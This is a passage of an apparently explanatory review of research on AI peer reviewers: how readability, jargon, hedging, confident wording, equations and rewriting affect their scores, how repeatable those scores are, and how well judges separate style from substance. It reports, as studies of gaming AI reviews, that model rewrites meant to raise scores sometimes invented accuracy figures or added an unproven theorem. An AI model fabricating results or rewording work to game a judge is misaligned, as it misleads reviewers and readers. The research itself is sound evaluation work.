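The results for abstract length were less consistent. ChatGPT gave higher scores to longer abstracts in 22 fields, such as History (0.218), and to shorter ones in 7, such as Clinical Medicine (−0.311). Kousha and Thelwall suggest that medical journals are an exception because they often require abstracts with fixed headings and strict word limits. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports that, among articles from 15 life science journals, headings such as "objectives", "methods" and "conclusions" were more common in the abstracts that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored below the median.

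### Why the wording may not earn the marks

Suppose ChatGPT gives higher scores to laboratory experiments than to surveys, regardless of style. Abstracts about experiments often contain long names for proteins, instruments and statistical methods, so they would have higher grade levels as well as higher scores. Replacing the long words with short ones would not change the scores.

ChatGPT does seem to have such preferences. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of tourism research in which ChatGPT tended to score articles with complex statistical methods higher and survey research lower. In library and information science, two further studies found that language models gave higher scores to papers with more technical terminology, theory, statistics, experiments and algorithms, and lower scores to papers about libraries, students or surveys. These findings don't establish a bias, since papers with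 advanced statistics may often be better research, but they do show that technical language is closely tied to the kind of work a paper reports.

The life science study also suggests that the model does not simply favour long words. Words about cells, genomics and mice were more common in the higher-scoring abstracts, and "mouse" is a short, ordinary word. "We" was also more common in those abstracts, while "was" and "were" were more common in the lower-scoring ones.

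Comparing ChatGPT with human experts only partly solves the problem. If ChatGPT scores genomics papers higher than the experts do, and those papers use more complex wording, its scores will correlate more strongly with complexity even if it has no preference for complex wording. That would still be a bias, but plainer writing wouldn't help anyone overcome it. Separating a preference for certain topics from a preference for complex wording requires rewording the same paper, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did.

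If wording does matter, the reason may be the models' training text. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that a model may have seen many poor manuscripts written in plain language, or many texts in which people treated difficult prose as a sign of scholarship. Models also write complex prose. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of machine-learning papers with reviews by five language models. The human reviews had an average Flesch–Kincaid grade of 12.1, while those by the four general-purpose models ranged from 14.5 to 15.7. A model might rate complex prose highly because it resembles its own, but neither study tested this.

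A preference for complexity would also favour women in several arts, humanities and social science fields. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) reused Kousha and Thelwall's readability data and found that, in those fields, abstracts with a woman as first author had higher reading grade levels on average.

### Separating jargon from other long words

A readability index scores a necessary technical term and an ornamental long word the same way. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, measured the two separately in the abstracts of 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. Zheng counted the syllables in words of three or more syllables and used a list of field-specific vocabulary to sort those words into jargon and general language. "Convolutional" would normally count as jargon and "comprehensive" as general language.

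The submissions had 124,615 human reviews, written at the time, and 81,850 AI reviews, which one family of models produced from a single prompt between February and April 2025. The AI reviewer therefore judged the 2018 papers and the 2025 papers by the same standard. If the link between long words and its scores changed over the years, the papers must have changed. A change in the human link alone would more likely mean that the human reviewers had changed.

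Zheng estimated how much higher an abstract scored if it ranked at the 90th percentile for a feature instead of the middle, with the other features and the abstract's length held constant. The differences are in standard deviations of the review score:

| Feature | Human reviewers, 2018–2020 | Human reviewers, 2023–2025 | AI reviewer, 2018–2020 papers | AI reviewer, 2023–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
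| General long words | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.109 | 0.094 |
| Jargon | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Varied sentence length | 0.045 | 0.052 | −0.020 | −0.001 |

The AI reviewer kept giving higher scores to abstracts with many long general words after human reviewers stopped doing so. Jargon made almost no difference to the AI reviewer's scores. The studies in library and information science didn't separate technical terms from the kind of research that uses them, which may be why their results seem to conflict with this one. Zheng made a similar mistake in an earlier analysis based on a list of "hype" words, and withdrew the result after finding that the list mostly picked up ordinary machine-learning vocabulary and so measured topic instead of style.

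Even the effect of general long words, 0.094 standard deviations, is small. If the AI reviewer's scores had a standard deviation of one point, the effect would be less than a tenth of a point. That could change the decision on a borderline paper but not on a poor one.

Zheng suggests that human reviewers stopped giving credit for elaborate prose when software made it easy to produce. The timing makes this uncertain, because reviewers' preference for long words had already almost vanished in the 2023 round, whose papers were submitted before ChatGPT's release. The yearly figures are also noisy, as the preference was near zero in 2020 and then recovered until 2022. To check that the overall decline wasn't a statistical accident, Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 random word lists, and none showed a decline as large as the one for long words.

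The AI reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.245 with the human scores, which Zheng describes as close to the usual agreement between two human reviewers. A conference that checked only this correlation would therefore have no reason to suspect that the AI and human reviewers were responding to different features of the writing.

Like Kousha and Thelwall's study, Zheng's shows which papers scored well but not why. Zheng measured only the abstracts, whereas the AI reviewer read whole papers, often in versions that authors had revised. The random word lists support the claim that human reviewers changed, but they don't establish that long words caused the AI reviewer's higher scores.

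### When the authors are also models

In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range of features in whole papers. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek models write 100 more papers on the same topics. The models invented plausible results because running the experiments would have taken too long. An AI reviewer then scored all 200 papers. It was built on DeepSeek-R1, which had also come up with the ideas for the AI-written papers.

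The AI reviewer tended to give higher scores to papers with a higher Flesch–Kincaid grade (a correlation of 0.19) or a greater share of distinct words (0.28), and lower scores to papers that were longer (−0.19) or had a greater share of subordinate clauses (−0.27). Subordinate clauses usually make prose harder to read, so not everything that makes reading harder went with a higher score.

These correlations are weak evidence about style because AI wrote some of the 200 papers and humans wrote the others. The AI-written papers averaged 6.21 points and the human-written ones 5.94. The AI-written papers also showed all four features that went with higher scores: a higher grade level (13.3 against 11.5), more varied vocabulary, fewer subordinate clauses and a shorter average length. If the reviewer preferred those papers for some other reason, all four correlations could appear even if style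 had no effect on the scores. Calculating the correlations for the human-written papers alone would have avoided this problem.

Grade levels can also hide differences in style. The AI-written papers had shorter sentences than the human ones (9.3 words against 11.8), which should have lowered their grade by about one. Their grade was higher because their words were longer, by about 0.23 syllables on average. Li, Gu and colleagues also found that scores rose when a model polished the human papers, but polishing changes many features at once.

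### Equations

None of these results establishes whether equations raise an AI reviewer's scores, because abstracts seldom contain equations and readability indices don't measure them. Most of the evidence on mathematics concerns how often models discuss it rather than how they score it.

Żurawicki and colleagues collected reviews of 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They used a language model to label whether each review discussed a specific equation or formal result, and its labels matched their own on 96.6 percent of a small sample. The mathematics came up in 43 percent of human reviews and 76 percent of GPT-5's. When the human review of a paper didn't mention the mathematics, GPT-5's review did in 69 percent of cases at ICLR and 67 percent at NeurIPS. DeepSeek-V3's did in only 23 percent, so not all language models focus on the mathematics as often as GPT-5.

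GPT-5's reviews were also 2.7 times as long as the human ones, which gave them more room to mention an equation. A review can also mention an equation to criticise it. GPT-5's ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other, so its extra attention to mathematics didn't obviously distort its scores. Żurawicki and colleagues see this attention as a possible strength, because a model may check formal results that people skip.

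In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), seven AI judges graded more than 1,300 university-level proofs written by five AI models. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with denser LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas (correlations of 0.169 and 0.157). For the newer GPT-5.2 Pro, the correlation was −0.036, which is indistinguishable from zero. The positive correlations need not reflect a bias, because a proof with more formulas may be more complete. Proofs also need notation more than many research papers do.

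*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR submissions in more formal and explicit technical language, and again in plainer language. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites on a ten-point scale. On average, the formal versions scored 0.142 points above the originals and the plain versions 0.034 points above. Some of the formal versions' gain probably came from the rewriting itself, since the plain versions also gained. The formal versions scored about 0.11 points higher than the plain ones. More sophisticated vocabulary and syntax had almost no effect, which is a reason to doubt that long words alone explain the earlier correlations, at least for recent models.

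The difference also depended on which model did the rewriting. Under the standard review instructions, Claude's formal versions scored 0.17 points higher than its plain ones, while GPT-5.5's scored only 0.035 points higher. Some of the gain may be deserved, because a more explicit technical description can make a method easier to understand and check.

This experiment tested technical language but not additional mathematics. A program checked that the code blocks containing the main equations stayed the same, so the formal versions gained no new displayed equations. No published experiment appears to have added needless equations to an otherwise unchanged paper and compared an AI reviewer's scores for the two versions. Researchers have tested a nonsense equation on human readers, but there is only indirect evidence that unnecessary equations raise AI reviewers' scores. A proper test would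 also need a version with the same amount of extra text but no equations, because adding an equation also makes a paper longer.

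## Whether rewording alone raises a paper's score

Rewording a paper can change the score an AI reviewer gives it, even when the method and results stay the same. The clearest effect is a penalty for hedging. All six models in the main experiment gave lower scores to papers full of words such as "may" and "appears". There is much less evidence that confident wording scores higher than ordinary academic prose, and a modest change in vocabulary makes almost no difference. Automated rewrites that respond to a reviewer's criticisms can raise scores by nearly half a point, but some also change what the paper claims.

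### How repeatable the scores are

Any effect of wording has to be distinguished from the variation between repeated reviews of the same paper. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews. Zongrui Yang and colleagues had each model review 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5 percent of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did this for just over 30 percent. Still, the ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5 to 100 percent of papers, depending on the model.

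Voss regards even a one-point change between two reviews of the same paper as a basic failure. That seems too harsh, because the test requires ten identical scores in a row. A model that gave every paper its usual score 94.5 percent of the time would pass on only about 57 percent of papers. But a one-point change does matter for a paper near the acceptance threshold.

A model can give a paper nearly the same score each time and still rank papers unreliably. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, scored 11,513 papers three times from their abstracts alone. The standard deviation of a paper's three scores averaged 0.227 points, yet the rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.363. This is probably because the model gave most papers similar scores, so a small change could move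 a paper far up or down the list.

Averaging scores doesn't remove a bias shared by every run or every reviewer. In a test on 230 papers, averaging up to five runs did nothing to correct GPT-4o-mini's tendency to reject too few.

Scores can also change when a developer updates a model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) traces this drift and warns against treating the scores as stable measurements of a paper's quality. A style bias measured in one version may therefore be larger, smaller or absent in the next.

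### The experiment on confident wording

The best evidence on wording alone comes from Macharla Vasu and colleagues, who took 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of ICLR's 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each of the 504 papers: native, non-native, assured and tentative. It rewrote each section without seeing the others, so it couldn't import material from them. The researchers told it to keep every claim, number, citation and technical term, and to keep the length about the same. It left between 57 and 80 percent of sentences unchanged, depending on the version.

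The six AI reviewers were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open-weight models. Their training data ended before 2026, so they could not have learned which papers the conference accepted. This precaution was sensible because *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* found that recent models can identify who wrote already-decided papers from the titles. The early cutoff also means that none of the six is among today's newest models.

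The table gives the percentage of papers on which each version scored higher, and the percentage that the model would have accepted in only one of the two versions:

| Reviewer | Assured scored higher | Tentative scored higher | Accepted only if assured | Accepted only if tentative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
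| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM4.7 | 55 | 19 | 19.6 | 7.9 |

All six models favoured the assured versions, and probably none of these preferences is due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference was the most lopsided. It scored the assured version higher on about 200 papers, the tentative version higher on about 30, and the two equally on the rest. The assured versions averaged 4.58 and the tentative ones 4.17.

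When Claude Sonnet reviewed an unchanged paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.49. The difference between two single reviews of the same text would then have a standard deviation of $0.49 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.69$, so on any one paper the effect of wording is smaller than the noise. Across 504 papers the noise mostly averages out. The standard error of the average gap is about

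$$\frac{0.69}{\sqrt{504}} \approx 0.03$$

and the observed gap is more than 13 times as large. The researchers estimated the noise from only ten papers, but the estimate would have to be far too low to change this conclusion.

Claude Sonnet would have accepted about 106 papers only in the assured version and 14 only in the tentative one, so assured wording raised its acceptance rate by 18.2 percentage points. A gap of 0.41 points had such a large effect because the two average scores lie on either side of the 4.5 threshold, where a change from 4 to 5 reverses the decision. GPT-5.5's average scores were both around 3.5, and far fewer of its decisions changed. The 21 percent figure applies to a model whose typical score is close to the threshold, and a different threshold would have given a different figure.

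Gemini 3.5 Flash changed its decision on 25.2 percent of papers, slightly more than Claude Sonnet's 23.8 percent, but the flips went both ways and the acceptance rate rose by only 5 points. Most of these flips were probably noise, because Gemini's noise across repeated reviews was 1.24 points and 22 percent of its decisions also flipped between the native and non-native versions, almost equally in each direction. It gave assured versions an average score of 4.74 and tentative ones 4.52, a gap of 0.22 with a standard error of about 0.08. This preference for assured wording is probably real but weaker than Claude Sonnet's, and it wasn't significant in a follow-up on 126 papers.

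The preference for assured wording was significant among both accepted and rejected papers for every model except Gemini, whose preference was not significant among the rejected ones. The preference also held when the review instructions changed. On 126 papers, Claude Sonnet favoured the assured version on 36 percent and the tentative one on 4 percent. The figures were 35 and 4 percent with one shorter set of instructions, and 41 and 6 percent with another.

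Claude Sonnet responds strongly to hedging even though its scores agree closely with those of human reviewers, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured how close a reviewer's score came to the average of a paper's other human reviewers, on a scale where 1 is an exact match. Claude Sonnet scored 0.882, while human reviewers scored 0.835. A reviewer that avoids extreme scores does well on this measure, so the result doesn't establish that Claude Sonnet has better judgement than people.

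### A penalty for hedging more than a reward for confidence

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers systematically reward confident rhetoric. Their main comparison can't establish this, because a gap between assured and tentative versions could mean that the tentative ones lost marks rather than that the assured ones gained them. The tentative versions also differed much more from the original papers in how often they hedged. They had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the assured versions.

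The researchers also had the six models score the originals. These are the average scores for all five versions, with those for the native and non-native versions rounded to one decimal place:

| Reviewer | Original | Native | Non-native | Assured | Tentative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
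| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM4.7 | 6.28 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

Every model scored the tentative versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the assured versions significantly higher than the originals, by just 0.07 and 0.12 points. Claude Sonnet and Gemini scored the assured versions significantly lower.

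The originals are an imperfect baseline because the rewriting changed more than how confident the wording was. Claude Opus 5 also removed every reference to an appendix, and the researchers don't report removing these references from the originals. The AI reviewers never received the appendices, but a model might still score a paper higher for mentioning further proofs or experiments in an appendix. This could help explain why Gemini scored all four rewrites at least half a point below the originals.

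The native and non-native versions are a fairer baseline because the same model wrote them under the same rules, and they contained only 2.3 and 1.5 hedges per thousand words. Compared with them, the assured versions scored at most about 0.1 points higher with any model, while the tentative versions scored about 0.1 points lower with GPT-5.5, 0.5 lower with Gemma 3 and 0.8 lower with GLM4.7. Nearly all of the gap between assured and tentative papers is therefore a penalty for heavy hedging.

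A further experiment with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, in which a rule-based program changed hedges and boosters separately, supports this reading. Adding hedges to the assured versions, up to 7 per thousand words, lowered the scores from all three models. Claude Sonnet preferred the version without the extra hedges on 39 percent of papers and the version with them on 6 percent. This was almost the same result as in the main comparison, though this experiment used only about half as many hedges. Removing boosters from the assured versions had a significant effect only with Claude Sonnet, which preferred the versions that kept them.

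Adding boosters to the tentative versions lowered scores from all three models. Perhaps text that is both cautious and emphatic seems inconsistent, or the program's insertions read awkwardly. Awkward insertions could also explain part of the effect of the added hedges. They can't explain the main result, because that result came from text rewritten by a language model instructed to keep it fluent.

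### Whether hedging changes the claim

A lower score is fair if the tentative version claims less. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve the strength of each claim, but the sample passages, taken from their own paper, show how difficult this is. The original says that they "evaluate" whether the content has survived, while the tentative version says that they "attempt to assess" it, which leaves open whether they succeeded. Another passage names Claude Sonnet as the model with the largest effect. The tentative version says that this effect "appears to occur" for Claude Sonnet, which adds doubt about a result shown in the paper's own table.

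The assured versions can also change a claim. The original says that a rewrite "should preserve" a paper's content, which is a requirement. The assured version changes this to "preserves", which sounds as if the requirement has been met.

Marks for individual criteria help distinguish a fair response to rewording from a bias. Suppose an author changes "daily quizzes raise test scores" to "daily quizzes may raise test scores" without changing the data. The finding is less significant, but the data support it better. A careful reviewer might give a lower mark for significance and the same or higher marks for soundness and evidence. All six models instead gave the confidently worded versions higher marks on all three criteria.

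The tentative versions' lower marks for evidence are the hardest to defend, because both versions reported the same results. Lower marks for soundness are more understandable where hedges obscure what the researchers did. Three of the models also rated the confident versions clearer. Claude Sonnet rated the confident version clearer ten times as often as it did the tentative one.

The penalty is probably part bias and part reasonable response to unusual writing, because few authors would hedge every 74 words or express doubt about figures in their own tables. A more realistic experiment would add hedges only where the evidence is weak, and would have experts confirm that the two versions make equally strong claims. If AI reviewers also penalised those hedges, they would give authors a reason to remove honest caveats.

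### Exaggerated claims

There is little evidence on what happens when authors overstate their results. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a single paper. GPT-4o scored the paper out of 100, five times in its original form and five times with sentences added to the abstract and conclusion that exaggerated its contribution but contained no data. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.4.

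The original scored 85, 85, 87, 87 and 85, and the exaggerated version scored 85, 92, 92, 85 and 88. The difference of 2.6 points has a standard error of about 1.6, so it could easily be chance. The test also used only one paper, so we can't tell how GPT-4o would score others, and the model is now old. If the effect were real, it would be worse than a preference for confident prose, because unsupported claims weaken a paper and should lower its score.

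### Richer vocabulary made almost no difference

None of the six models had a statistically significant preference between native and non-native versions, a very different result from the comparison of assured and tentative versions. GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher on 17 percent of papers and the non-native version higher on 14 percent. The figures were 19 and 21 percent for Claude Sonnet, and 33 and 32 percent for Gemini.

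This fits the possibility that complex wording goes with high scores only because of the papers' topics or methods. But the rewrites may have been too similar to reveal an effect. The native versions had a more varied vocabulary, but they scored only slightly higher on the Gunning Fog index, which estimates reading difficulty from sentence length and long words (an average of 17.4, against 16.8 for the non-native versions). Real papers can differ much more. The experiment makes it unlikely that light editing of vocabulary has a large effect, but it doesn't show what would happen if an author replaced most of a paper's plain words with long ones.

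Four of the six models tended to give the native versions higher marks for clarity, while the marks for soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed. This is how a reviewer should respond to better phrasing. Claude Sonnet, like GPT-5.5, could also tell the two versions apart when instructed to weigh style. It then favoured the native version on 44 percent of papers and the non-native version on 10 percent.

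The researchers also combined the two kinds of rewriting for 126 papers, comparing a version with native phrasing and tentative claims to one with non-native phrasing and assured claims. Claude Sonnet gave the non-native, assured version the higher score on 24 percent of papers and the native, tentative version the higher score on 4 percent. Four of the six models had a significant preference in this direction. Authors who write in a second language may therefore lose little from a narrower range of phrases, but they could lose marks if they hedge more than native speakers do.

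GPT-5.5 showed a statistically significant preference for native phrasing in one part of this follow-up, when both versions were worded confidently. That result deserves little weight, because with 12 comparisons (two for each of six models), there is nearly an even chance of at least one significant result even if no model has a preference.

### Rewriting a paper in response to its review

Baumann and colleagues found a larger gain when they let a model rewrite papers more freely. They used 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers, four sets of rewriting instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three AI reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewer.

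The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues see this as a sign of self-preference, a judge's tendency to give higher scores to text written by itself or a related model. That may be right, but a shared developer doesn't guarantee higher scores. In the experiment on confident wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the original papers to Claude Opus 5's confident rewrites.

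Baumann and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate wording, although they describe the changes as cosmetic. The rewriting model received the AI reviewer's first review of the paper and had to respond to the review's criticisms, so it could explain a step the reviewer found unclear or narrow a claim the reviewer thought too broad. One of the four sets of instructions also asked for phrasing that would sway an AI reviewer. A rewrite by a model that hadn't seen the review would have shown how much of the gain came from restyling alone.

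Some of the edits added content that the research didn't support. The researchers examined five papers whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures for an experiment that nobody had run, and another had gained a theorem with no proof in the original. The invented figures looked like evidence, so a human reviewer could also give credit for them. Since the researchers examined only five papers, all with large gains, it isn't clear how much such additions contributed to the average rise.

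The rewrites also added hedges, which seems at odds with the penalty for hedging that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found. On average, the rewriting model added 52 hedging words per paper and removed 29, a net gain of 23. Baumann and colleagues report this as a 78 percent increase, but that figure compares additions with removals, not the total number of hedges before and after. In a 7,000-word paper, the net gain would be about 3 per thousand words, roughly a quarter of the increase in the tentative versions.

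The two results can therefore both be right. A few hedges that limit an overstated claim might satisfy a reviewer who had complained about it, while hedges throughout a paper make the authors seem unsure of their own work. Alternatively, the extra hedges may have lowered the scores while other edits raised them by more. The rewrites also added more emphasis words, such as "strong" and "robust", than they removed (34 versus 23 per paper), and no one has tested each kind of edit separately.

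### Whether polish is quality

One objection is that the rewritten papers deserve their higher scores because rewriting improved them. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can improve readability and grammar, but reply that their rewrites added no experiments, aimed to please an AI reviewer and were not checked by a person, even though authors are responsible for anything a model invents. They also found that rewriting made papers more alike. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529. Widespread AI rewriting could therefore make scientific writing more uniform, even if each paper became clearer.

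These are good reasons to worry about the practice, but they don't show whether the papers improved. To find out, people would have to compare the original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which.

In the *LLM-REVAL* simulation, Li, Gu and colleagues had a model revise AI-written papers in response to AI reviews, then asked people whether the revisions had dealt with the reviewers' criticisms. They set aside 56 criticisms that no change to the text could fix. The revisions improved the relevant passage for 81 of the remaining 174 (47 percent). Revising a paper in response to an AI review can therefore improve it, but the human checkers looked only at passages connected with a criticism, so they could have missed new faults elsewhere.

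The revised papers' average score also rose, from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 AI-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written ones. Luck could explain part of this gain, because the researchers revised only papers that had scored below the acceptance threshold of 6. Some of those papers had probably received unusually low scores by chance and would have done better in a second review without any changes. Scoring the unrevised papers again would have shown how much of the gain came from chance.

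Li, Gu and colleagues came closer to testing wording alone. They had a model polish the wording of human-written papers one paragraph at a time, which was meant to leave the content intact. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model had polished 40 percent of the text. This gain is smaller than the one in Baumann's experiment, perhaps because part of that larger gain came from answering the reviewer's criticisms. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rewording only the abstract could also raise AI reviewers' scores.

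AI polishing doesn't always raise a paper's score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave papers lower scores after Claude Opus 5 had rewritten them. These two models may favor different kinds of writing from DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that was the main reviewer in *LLM-REVAL*, or the missing references to appendices may have counted against the rewrites.

AI reviewers and people don't always prefer the same papers either. Li, Gu and colleagues selected the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer had most strongly favoured an AI-written paper over a human-written one on the same topic. The AI-written papers averaged 6.5 and the human-written ones 5.68. Human judges preferred the human-written paper in 57 percent of cases and the AI-written one in 33 percent. The sample is small, and these are the pairs in which the AI reviewer was most likely to have overrated the AI-written paper. The AI-written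 papers also contained made-up results, so the judges may have objected to weak research rather than polished prose.

Clearer prose makes a paper easier to understand and use, so the paper deserves a higher mark for clarity and perhaps a slightly higher overall score. Its mark for evidence shouldn't rise if the results are the same, unless the original was so unclear that a reviewer couldn't follow them. The AI reviewers came close to this standard when only the range of vocabulary changed, but not when the amount of hedging changed, because the tentative papers also lost marks for evidence. Baumann and colleagues compared only overall scores, so their experiment can't show whether the reviewers thought the rewritten papers were clearer or better supported.

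## Whether presentation can hide empty or faulty research

AI reviewers miss many serious flaws in well-written research, and they sometimes favour accepting a paper even after pointing out its problems. It is much less clear whether good presentation causes these failures, because most experiments that put flaws into papers don't change the writing style. They therefore can't show whether the reviewer would have caught the same flaw in plainer prose.

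In this made-up example, three judges score four versions of the same paper out of 10:

| Version | Rewards style but sees the flaw | Misses the flaw only in confident prose | Misses the flaw in any prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, plain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sound, confident | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Flawed, plain | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Flawed, confident | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 |

Confident prose hides the flaw only from the judge in the middle column. The judge in the left column takes off a point for the flaw in either style, although confident prose adds half a point to the score. If an experiment used only confidently written papers, the flaw wouldn't affect the other two judges' scores, and the results wouldn't show which of them the style had misled.

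### Hollow and flawed ideas in persuasive language

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, varied both style and substance. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, uses research ideas from 600 NeurIPS and ICLR papers in fields that include computer science, biology and economics. It has 15 versions of each idea, with DeepSeek-V3 as the rewriting model:

| What changes | Versions |
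|---|---|
| Nothing of importance | the original; a paraphrase; a plain version without rhetoric |
| Style only | longer; grander; overconfident; more emphasis on novelty; more emphasis on applications; grand, novel and useful all at once |
| Substance | hollow; flawed; enriched with more information |
| Both | hollow but grand and novel; flawed but confident; enriched and longer |

Suppose the idea is to choose half of a school's classes at random, give them a quiz after each lesson and compare their test scores with those of the other classes. A hollow version might promise to transform learning through the science of memory without saying what the researchers would compare. A flawed version might let teachers decide whether to use quizzes and then credit the quizzes with any difference in scores, even though the teachers who chose quizzes may have been keener. A confidently worded version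 of the flawed proposal would add that the comparison will prove the benefit beyond doubt.

Six LLM judges scored the ideas on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity under three conditions: with no background literature, with a fixed set of papers from the idea's field, and with the 50 papers a search ranked as most relevant to the idea. The judges saw only the titles and abstracts of these papers, and within each condition every version of an idea came with the same list.

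### What the three measures count

The Style Bias Index is meant to show how much a score changes when only the style does. If $s$ is the score of the styled version, $r$ the score of the paraphrase and $n$ the score of the plain version, the index averages

$$|(s - n) - (r - n)| = |s - r|$$

The plain version's score cancels out, so the index is the average gap between the scores of a styled version and a paraphrase, regardless of which scored higher. For example, if the styled version scores 7 and the paraphrase 6, the result is 1 whether the plain version scored 5 or 9.

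Because the index ignores direction, it counts random variation as bias. Suppose the styled version of one idea scores 7 and its paraphrase 6, while for another idea the scores are 6 and 7. Style made no difference on average, yet the index is 1. A judge with no style preference, whose scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, would have an index of about 0.56. The four general-purpose judges averaged 0.566. Their scores may have varied less than this hypothetical judge's, in which case noise wouldn't explain the whole result, but the index alone can't establish a style bias. Comparing two paraphrases of the same idea would have given a baseline for random variation.

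The index also includes clarity scores, which should change when the wording does. Clarity had the largest gap of the five criteria, at 1.185 points, followed by feasibility at 0.702. If the clarity figure comes from the same judges and settings as the average, leaving clarity out would lower the index from 0.57 to about 0.41.

The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the stronger idea scores higher. The enriched version should beat the plain one, and the plain one should beat the hollow and flawed versions. The Adversarial Win Rate does the same for pairs in which a strong idea in plain language competes with a weak one in persuasive language. Both rates count a tie as a failure, so a rate of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was guessing. Three imaginary judges, each given ten pairs, show why:

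| Judge | Stronger idea higher | Tie | Weaker idea higher | Rate | Rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right, often ties | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Guesses, never ties | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guesses, often ties | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The general-purpose judges averaged 0.504 for substance recognition and 0.554 for adversarial wins. Judges could get either figure by guessing, or by usually being right but giving many tied scores. Ji and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred.

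### How the judges did

The averages also hide very large differences between judges. Lower is better for the Style Bias Index, and higher is better for the two rates:

| Judge | Literature | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| | Fixed | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| | Searched | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 1.35 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
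| | Fixed | 1.42 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| | Searched | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| | Fixed | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| | Searched | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| | Fixed | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| | Searched | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest case of style outweighing substance. Without background literature, it scored the strong, plain idea above the weak, persuasive one only 1 percent of the time. Ties alone probably don't explain this, because its scores for different versions of an idea were usually far apart. But it is a small model from 2024, and Qwen3.5-4B, which is half its size, scored the strong idea higher in 94 percent of the same comparisons. Qwen3.5-4B also did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, though many of the larger model's apparent failures may have been ties, since its low Style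 Bias Index suggests that it often gave different versions the same score.

Giving the judges background literature didn't make them better at recognising substance. With the searched papers, the average Style Bias Index fell from 0.73 to 0.32, but the Substance Recognition Rate also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44. The long list of papers may have led some judges to give every version a similar score, which would lower both figures. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama trained on peer reviews, had a Style Bias Index of only 0.08 with the fixed literature, but both its rates were zero, probably because it gave nearly every version the same score.

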